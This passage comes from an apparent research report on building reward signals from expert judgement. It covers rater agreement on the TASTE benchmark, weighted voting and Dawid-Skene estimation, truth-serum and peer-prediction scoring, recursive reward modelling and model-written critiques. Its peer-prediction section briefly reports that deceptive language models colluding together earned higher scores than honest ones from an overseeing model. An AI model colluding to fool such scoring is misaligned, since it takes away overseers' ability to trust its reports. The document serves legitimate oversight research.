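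The two pairs never spoke to each other, so conformity within a pair cannot produce agreement between them. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
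| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strongly confident ones afterwards, but this comparison changes both the timing and the confidence level. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident judgements it rose by nine points, but there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the margin of error on the change is about 16 points either way. Discussion may also have changed which judgements people felt sure of. If its main effect had been to remove mistakes, agreement with outsiders should have risen more widely. The table is compatible with discussion correcting mistakes in some cases and leading pairs to conclusions that outsiders don't share in others.

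Transcripts of the discussions show that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one was unaware of earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading, but different expectations about an experiment that nobody has run may remain however long the researchers talk. The researchers also had little feedback on which to base their expectations, because the proposals were for projects of about four months, and someone with four years' experience could have completed at most a dozen.

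To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, and only if that researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion. Pairs could combine proposals from different questions, and there were 166 in all. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how often other experts would agree with the labels, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate was 77%, and would have ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the cap removed. A more conventional comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

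The filters clearly raise agreement, but they leave few comparisons. With four researchers, 45 questions and three possible pairs per question, the researchers could have expressed about 540 preferences between proposals for the same question. Only 19 pairs of this kind passed the filters. The 77% therefore describes the few cases where someone saw a large difference and felt sure of it. Kahneman and Klein's warning applies here too, since two confident researchers may agree because a proposal fits a story that both have learned. Obvious cases are defensible for testing models, because a model that fails on them is unlikely to do better on subtle ones. But a reward model has to score everything the policy writes, and most of that would not pass the filters.

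The filters also leave two of the ten researchers supplying most of the labels, with 38 and 27 of the 92, while four supplied none. People who express strong confidence and use the ends of the scale therefore have more influence on the benchmark, but the data don't show that they judge research better than their more hesitant colleagues.

### How much a score on 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal in 60% of pairs, and the lowest chose it in about 41%. For a model that guesses, the standard error on 92 pairs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so Fable 5's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be roughly 40%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

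Other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. That implies a score of only about a quarter on the other 18, possibly because the models often considered how well a proposal answered its question, which both they and the researchers had been told to ignore. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Part of the models' shortfall therefore comes from failing to follow the marking scheme rather than from poor judgement of research.

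Models that did well on other tests did not reliably do well on TASTE. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The lowest score, about 41%, is within the range that guessing produces, so it is not evidence that a model systematically prefers what these researchers dislike.

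It is less clear that experts beat models by 17 points (77% to 60%), because the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs, while each model had judged them alone. Before discussion, the researchers barely agreed with each other.

Another objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone on each batch of 15 proposals and then 60 minutes in discussion. That is ten minutes per proposal, which is very little for deciding whether two people should spend four months on something. The models could not search the literature and typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens, or several pages. Cooper's experience supports the objection, since she changed her ratings considerably when she reviewed them. But more time cannot remove differences in expectations or values, which accounted for 44% of the disagreements. Giving researchers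 half a day for each of twenty proposals, with access to earlier papers, would show how much of the disagreement came from haste.

### Reviewers, physicians and business experts

Academic reviewing is the best-studied case of experts judging work without an answer key. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees differed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed. The committees therefore agreed on 74% and 77% of papers, but both rejected most papers and would often have agreed by chance, so kappa is only about a third in each year. This is still well above the kappa of 0.06 for TASTE's unfiltered judgements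 before discussion, where experts agreed on 53% of two-way choices. TASTE's agreement may be lower partly because its proposals had already passed several rounds of selection and were more alike than a conference's submissions.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but LMCA's raters similarly had clearer reasons for their scores at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. This is a problem for training because a policy quickly learns to avoid obviously bad work, and its reward then depends on the distinctions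 experts make least reliably.

Conference reviews can still supply labels if most of them are discarded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident, gave similar marks for soundness, and on average rated the paper clearly high or clearly low. After further checks on the extracted text, 1,099 research proposals remained, about 3% of the submissions. The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, but the benchmark asks whether a plan is sound before anyone runs it. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the agreement between such judgements cannot be measured.

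Physicians had a narrower task in *HealthBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark for answers to health questions that 262 physicians helped build. They judged whether an answer met a criterion written beforehand, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician matched those of the others. The physicians disagreed enough for this to happen even though the criteria were specific and medical training provides far more feedback than training in philosophy.

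In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked how easily a model can learn to imitate individual experts. Nine people from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Before training on these scores, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. After fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores, its accuracy ranged from 22% to 46% across experts.

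After scoring, the experts also described their own criteria in a questionnaire. Lin and colleagues modified the model using each expert's professional background, and then again with the stated criteria added. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. Experts may be unable to put into words what guides their scores, or they may have given tidy reasons that they thought of afterwards. The model, a small one from 2024, may also have made poor use of the text. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the result is a reason to check a rater's stated rules against that rater's scores before turning the rules into a rubric.

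A developer could raise every measure of agreement without improving the judgements, by keeping only the experts whom a model imitates easily or those who agree most with their colleagues. Selecting for easy imitation favours experts who already judge as the model does. Selecting for agreement with colleagues favours people with the same training, and removes dissenters who may have noticed something the others missed.

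### Errors that experts share

Four of the six people in LMCA's rating test are also the dataset's creators, and TASTE's ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Such groups can agree closely because their judgements are accurate, or because they learned the same habits from the same people. The experts in the study by Marcoci and colleagues did slightly worse than chance on a probability problem, which the researchers could detect only because the problem had a known answer. Without one, they could have measured only how consistently the experts chose.

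When the results of work can be measured, they can replace agreement between experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts plan series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent carried out the experiments. It measured how much computing time each planner needed to reach a given result. Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE covers safety proposals that nobody has carried out, so the two findings do not conflict. But a model that picked better projects than TASTE's researchers did would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

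No test can show whether a philosophical critique is correct. The nearest substitute is to recruit raters who are unlikely to share mistakes, such as philosophers who rely heavily on thought experiments and philosophers who distrust them. If both groups give a critique 0.9, a habit peculiar to one school can't explain the score, but an assumption shared across the discipline still could.

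## Combining judgements without an answer key

When several experts rate the same critique and disagree, a developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from their ratings. The usual choice is a majority vote, or an average if the ratings are scores. Both give every rater equal weight, which is a mistake if some raters are much better than others.

Suppose three experts label critiques as sound or unsound. Ada is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A new critique is as likely to be sound as unsound. Ada calls it sound, while Ben and Cleo call it unsound. If the critique is sound, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is unsound, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the critique is sound is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though two of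 the three experts called it unsound. Over many critiques, the majority would be right 79% of the time and Ada alone 90%.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best rule for independent raters is a weighted vote. When there are two possible answers, a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Ada's weight is 2.20 and Ben's and Cleo's are 0.41 each, so it would take six raters like Ben to outvote her. A simple majority is best when all raters are equally accurate.

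The probability also depends on the share of critiques that are sound. If that share is only 30%, which is plausible for a collection with as many weak critiques as LMCA, the same three verdicts give a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.8.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

These weights depend on each expert's accuracy, which nobody can check directly when the answers are unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate this accuracy from the ratings alone in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, which contain errors even when no one can find out the true answer.

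Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo label 100 critiques. The counts below are the averages we would expect from their accuracies, but the procedure uses only the labels.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Critiques | Probability that Ada is right, first estimate | Probability that Ada is right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Ada | 18 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
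| Cleo | 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

1. Guess the true label of each critique by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the guesses. Ada is in the majority on 82 critiques, and Ben and Cleo on 76 each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each label is, as in the example above. When Ada disagrees with the other two, the probability that she is right is 0.31.
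4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain labels as fractions. For each of those 18 critiques, Ada now gets credit for 0.31 of a correct answer, and Ben and Cleo for 0.69 each.

The first repetition lowers Ada's estimated accuracy to 0.78 and her colleagues' to 0.70. By the sixth estimate of the labels, Ada is more likely to be right than wrong when she disagrees with both colleagues. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the accuracies take several hundred repetitions to settle at 0.90 for Ada and 0.60 for each colleague.

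This example uses a single accuracy for each rater and assumes that half of the critiques are sound. The full procedure also estimates the share of sound critiques and gives each rater separate error rates for sound and unsound ones, so it can account for a lenient rater who approves many unsound critiques but rarely rejects a sound one.

The raters' accuracies can be estimated from how often each pair agrees. Ada agrees with Ben on 58 critiques and with Cleo on 58, but Ben and Cleo agree on only 52. Two independent raters with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Accuracies of 0.9 for Ada and 0.6 for Ben and Cleo produce all three agreement rates, but so do 0.1 for Ada and 0.4 for the other two, with every label reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the data fit both versions equally well, so the developer has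 to assume that a particular rater is better than chance.

### When raters share mistakes

The procedure assumes that experts' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If a critique is sound, for example, Ben mislabelling it doesn't make Cleo more likely to do so. Experts who had the same teachers may well break this assumption. In the extreme case, Ben and Cleo are still right 60% of the time but always give the same label. They then agree on all 100 critiques, and Ada agrees with them on 58. From these figures, the procedure estimates an accuracy of 1.0 for Ben and Cleo and 0.58 for Ada. It treats the mistakes Ben and Cleo share as correct labels, and Ada's correct disagreements as errors.

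A much smaller correlation of 0.125 between Ben's errors and Cleo's is enough to hide Ada's advantage. Ben and Cleo would then agree on 58 critiques instead of 52, so every pair would have the same agreement rate, and the procedure would give all three raters an accuracy of 0.70.

The procedure also treats each rater as equally accurate on easy and hard critiques. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the rater's ability and the item's difficulty. This allows for critiques that everyone finds hard, but not for a blind spot that only some raters share. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if errors can depend on each other in any way, the ratings can at best narrow the estimate to a range. *STABLEVAL* (2026) warns that estimates of reliability may be unstable with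 few raters or few labels.

How much the procedure helps in practice depends on whether these assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters of mixed quality, whose errors presumably had no common cause. With three raters per item, the procedure was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for majority voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it on real verdicts from nine language models about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, the procedure was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. Its largest gain over majority voting on any of the four datasets was 0.8 points.

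### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Suppose each of n raters makes errors with variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average of their errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. With m independent raters it would be v / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six raters whose errors have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7, independent raters. Adding more raters of the same kind would never raise that number above 1 / ρ, which is 2.

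In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models came from seven families and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent raters. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent raters of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

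Developers often try to get independent opinions by changing the prompt or the supplier. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which together counted as about 2.6 independent raters. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family helped more than a new prompt. This advantage may not hold for the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. All three were 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they counted as 1.4 independent raters.

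A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a group of raters with a common weakness, the average measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

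Human panels may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same kind of task. But the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, so mistakes that most people made weren't counted. The annotators also didn't share a profession, so philosophers trained in the same tradition could be much less independent.

For philosophical critiques, ρ is unknown, because measuring raters' errors requires correct answers. The correlation between raters' scores is no substitute, since it would be high if all the raters were excellent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. A developer could build such a set from critiques that depend on logic, like those of the Aunt Dahlia argument. But raters who make independent errors in logic may still share intuitions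 about freedom, so ρ estimated from that set would probably be too low for the rest of the collection.

### Rewarding honest answers

So far the raters have reported what they really think. A developer who pays them for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to guess the popular answer instead. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that removes this incentive without needing the correct answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Predictions earn points for accuracy, and answers earn

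ln(actual share of people giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of raters will call a critique unsound, and 30% do. Each of them earns ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, while those who call it sound earn ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13.

The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds a critique unsound expects more people to share that verdict than someone who finds it sound would, and so expects the verdict to be more common than the average prediction. Answering honestly is therefore each person's best choice, provided that everyone else is honest and all raters start from the same background beliefs. This means the method can establish what raters believe, but it rewards a sincere mistake as much as a sincere insight.

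Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 100 students read the critique that wrongly finds an "ought" in the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument, and 60 call it sound. These 60 see no difficulty and on average predict that 85% of the class will call it sound. The other 40 have noticed that the premise only reports a belief, but they expect many classmates to miss this, so they predict 70%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%, but only 60% call the critique sound. "Unsound" gets 40%, more than the predicted 21%, so the rule correctly picks it against the majority.

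Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. In one, the true answer to a question is "no" and 60% of people answer "yes"; in the other, the true answer is "yes" and 90% do. People know these percentages but not which world they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" share fall between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is "no", only 60% vote "yes", which is less than people predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

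On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Pricing art is the closest of these tasks to rating critiques. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each of them allows for this when pricing an unfamiliar piece. An average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work in the right half of the market, but the majority got it right only 10% of the time, because the vote counted their shared knowledge once per person. Raters who know that most critiques are bad could vote down a good one in the same way.

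The guarantee assumes that people agree on how the votes would divide in each possible world, and philosophers from rival schools may not. If 30% of raters belong to a school whose size everyone else underestimates, its verdicts will be surprisingly popular whether or not they are right. If everyone misses a flaw, the rule has no dissenting votes to use. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the available evidence can still be wrong.

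The guarantee also holds only for a large panel. Ai and colleagues show that for a small, mixed panel of language models, the rule on average separates right answers from wrong ones less well than majority voting. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) adapted the rule for a panel of three models and treated the results as exploratory. If one of LMCA's six raters changes their mind, an answer's share moves by 17 percentage points, which is more than many of the surprises the rule is meant to detect.

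Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict another participant's answer, and doesn't use predictions about the group. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. An "expert" model, which can be small and weak, estimates the probability that one participant will give a particular answer, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is ln 4 = 1.39, and if it falls to 0.05, the score is −0.69.

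Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium when everyone shares the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A weaker version of this result holds even if beliefs differ, provided the pool is large and varied. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The second stage recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters.

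The theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not a group that colludes. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave them higher scores than it gave the honest ones. A much smaller expert did better. In another test, Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics but 0.02 in the humanities, which is discouraging for using the method on philosophical critiques. They suspect that prior beliefs differ more outside the sciences.

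None of these methods replaces a check on an expert panel's competence, because a panel with a common bias can satisfy all three and still be wrong. Their incentives for honesty matter less for LMCA's creators, who have little reason to lie about a critique, than for paid crowdworkers or models trained to earn a score.

### Keeping the disagreement

All the methods for finding a label, from majority voting to Dawid and Skene's, assume that there is one right label. If four utilitarians and two critics of utilitarianism on a panel give different verdicts because of their moral views, Dawid and Skene's procedure will treat the two critics as inaccurate and give them little weight.

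The alternative is to train on the spread of ratings. If four of six raters call a critique sound, the reward model learns to predict 67% instead of "sound". For scores, it can learn both an average and a range, for instance by predicting a bell curve. The range distinguishes a critique that everyone scores at 0.5 from one that half the panel scores at 0 and half at 1, even though both have the same average.

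*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that training on label distributions conflicts with Dawid and Skene's assumption of a single truth. It also measures how many ratings per item models need to learn the spread. With three annotators per item, models had made 81% of their eventual improvement in fitting the distribution of labels, but only 51% of their eventual improvement in predicting which items divide people. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94% and 89%. LMCA has fewer than 1.5 ratings per critique on average, so most of its critiques have no spread to learn from.

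Whether the spread in ratings is worth keeping depends on where it comes from. Some of it is noise, such as a misjudged proportion of correct claims or a preference for 0.5 over 0.6 that the rater could not explain. The spread looks like noise when raters who rescore a critique later, without seeing their old scores, differ from those scores by about as much as they differ from each other. Averaging is the right way to handle noise. If the errors are independent, the average of four ratings has half the standard deviation of a single rating.

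Raters can also disagree because a text is ambiguous. One of LMCA's positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, one of the dataset's creators. Some raters took it to conclude only that anthropics, the study of what to infer from one's own existence and situation, still matters to people sympathetic to pragmatism. Others thought it also concluded that pragmatism is compelling. A critique of a pragmatist axiom is much more central on the second reading, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 could each be correct for one reading, while their average of 0.55 would fit neither. Some model-written critiques raise a similar problem because they make a correct point and then continue in a way that suggests the model didn't understand it. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to say how much credit these deserve.

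A developer can detect ambiguity by asking raters to write down what they think the text claims. If raters who share a reading also give similar scores, the developer needs to rewrite the text or have each reading rated separately. Discussion among the raters often reveals ambiguity too.

Differences in values or basic intuitions remain after all of these checks. The raters agree on what the text means, repeat their scores when they reread it, and don't change them after discussion. Their scores on other critiques may also divide along the same lines. The critique about the person born without legs fits this description at least in part, since its strength scores depended on how compelling each rater found the example. Those scores average 0.63, and the lowest is 0.30. Adding two raters who share the lowest scorer's intuition and give the same score would bring the average down to 0.52, with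 no new argument on either side. More ratings make such an average more precise, but it still measures the make-up of the panel.

A developer who keeps the groups' scores separate can choose a different rule, such as setting the reward to the lower of the two groups' average scores. A critique that both groups score at 0.55 would then beat one that they score at 0.9 and 0.3, even though the second has a higher overall average. This rule would reward a policy for writing critiques that both groups find good, but it would also let either group block a sound objection that it dislikes.

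## Helping experts judge work they cannot assess alone

Averaging six ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when the work is too long or too technical for any of the six raters to assess. Suppose the policy writes a forty-page plan for a research project. An expert with an hour to review it can tell whether the plan is clear and roughly sensible, but not whether its sixty references support its claims or whether its statistics could detect the effect being studied. A reward model trained on such ratings would reward plans that look good in an hour's review, even if they have flaws that take longer to find.

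### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed giving the expert assistants that have themselves learned from reward models, on easier tasks. They call this recursive reward modelling. For the research plan, it could work like this:

1. The developer trains a model to check literature claims. It reads a sentence of the plan and the paper cited for it, and reports whether the paper supports the sentence. An expert can judge such a report in a few minutes by reading the relevant passage, so ordinary reward modelling is enough.
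2. The developer trains a second model in the same way to find flaws in experimental designs, and a third to find mistakes in planned analyses.
3. Experts rate whole plans with all three models' reports in front of them. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the planning policy trains against it.
4. The trained planner becomes an assistant for something harder still, such as choosing between programmes of twenty projects each.

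Agent k − 1 helps people evaluate the outputs of agent k. People still rate the outputs at every level, but they do a smaller share of the checking each time. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the scheme to a proof by induction. If the first agent is trustworthy, and each trustworthy agent helps people train another trustworthy one, then all of them are trustworthy.

This works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and if the assistants together cover everything that matters. In the example, no assistant checks whether the research question is worth asking. Experts may notice this themselves, but if they rely on the three reports, the policy can earn high rewards for well-designed experiments that aren't worth running. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions.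 They leave open whether early assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from level to level.

### How errors add up

Decomposition means dividing a judgement into smaller ones and combining the answers. Suppose a verdict on the plan depends on 50 judgements, each 98% reliable, and all of them have to be right. If errors are independent, the probability that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Halving the error rate to 1% raises it to 61%. Reaching 90% would require each judgement to be about 99.8% reliable.

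One way to reduce errors is to have three independent checkers make each judgement and take the majority verdict. The error rate per judgement then falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the whole assessment is right 94% of the time. These figures don't hold if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, as three copies of one model surely would.

The figure of 36% applies to arguments in which every step has to hold, such as a long proof or a philosophical argument with many premises. But a plan with one misread reference can still be good, and an expert who sees all the reports may discount an odd one. The same calculation applies to false alarms from assistants that look for faults. If each of 50 checks raises a false alarm 2% of the time, a flawless plan will get at least one 64% of the time.

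In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into pieces, a version of GPT-3 summarised the pieces, and the same model then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People compared summaries at each level without having read the book. Each comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read it first.

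For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

Such errors were hard to catch because raters judged each summary only against the text it was written from, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage. A rater one level up would see only the proposal of marriage and would mark down a summary that left it out. Decomposition still allows anyone who doubts the proposal to trace it back to the original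 passage.

### Questions that resist division

The dance was hard to recognise because the evidence lay outside the passage the model was reading. Wu and colleagues describe two more such cases. In a mystery, a detail in chapter two may matter only because of chapter thirty, so a summary of chapter two will probably omit it. Resentment between two characters may build through fifty remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form the book's theme.

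Research plans and philosophical arguments can also have flaws that appear only when their parts are read together. A design without random assignment can be acceptable, and so can an analysis that assumes random assignment, but a plan cannot combine them. An argument can use "free" to mean "not coerced" in its second premise and "able to do otherwise" in its fifth. Each premise is plausible, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the flaw. Decomposition suits questions whose evidence is in one place, such as whether a citation is accurate, but someone still has to read the whole work.

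Some work spans too many specialisms for one expert to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that specialists can help measure a model's accuracy even if each of them can only rule answers out. Suppose every question has five possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. Any wrong answer the model chooses then has a one-in-four chance of being the one ruled out. If the model chose the ruled-out answer on 10% of questions, its error rate is about 40% and its accuracy about 60%. This method needs a fixed list of answers with one correct, which a research plan does not have.

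### Models that write critiques

An assistant can also read the whole work and point out possible flaws, leaving the expert to decide whether each objection is sound. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to do this for short summaries of stories and articles. With eight model-written critiques, people found about 50% more flaws than they did without them, in about the same time.

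People who see more objections may accept more bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some summaries written with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest, though most were minor. For summaries that a model had written, help lowered the average quality rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that drop was justified.

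Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closes as models get larger, so a model may have information about a flaw that never appears in its critiques. A developer can give raters more time on the answers the model scores as most likely to be flawed, without showing anyone the scores.

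In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to rate critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model on these ratings, then used it to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

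CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater saw the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without a critique did so in 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped, because the raters who had them saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But a critic that only picks out answers for a second look is still useful to a developer with too few experts.

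CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs. It did this, and made trivial complaints, much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and seldom added their own. Their final critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

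McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They did not test whether a policy trained on assisted ratings would write better code, because that would have been too expensive. They also warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. Two years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still reported no known documented case of a leading developer using such oversight protocols in production.

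Inserting known bugs is a method worth copying for philosophy. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they knew what the bug was, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. A philosopher could take a good argument, change the meaning of one term halfway through, and record the change. Critics and raters would then have something close to a correct answer, although planted flaws may be easier to find, or stranger, than the ones policies produce.

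Another option is to add levels of critique. LMCA's raters already judge critiques instead of positions, and they could also judge replies to critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. At each level, a participant read two contributions from every level below and then answered the question. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% after reading answers, 91% after reading critiques, and 94% after reading critiques of critiques.

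Much of this gain came from extra effort. A majority vote among direct answers that took as much total effort as the full chain was right 86% of the time, so the critiques themselves added eight points. One round of critique provided nearly all the benefit when Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote the chain for harder mathematics questions. People scored 44% alone, then 69%, 70% and 66% at successive levels of critique.

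*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result with models as judges of code and logic puzzles. A single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a longer exchange between opposing models. The critique helped in three of five pairings of judge and critic, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it.

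### When experts see the model's answer first

People can fail in the same way. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and *automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook signs that it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of how these biases affect people who check a model's answers. Both used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, because few participants would know the answers.

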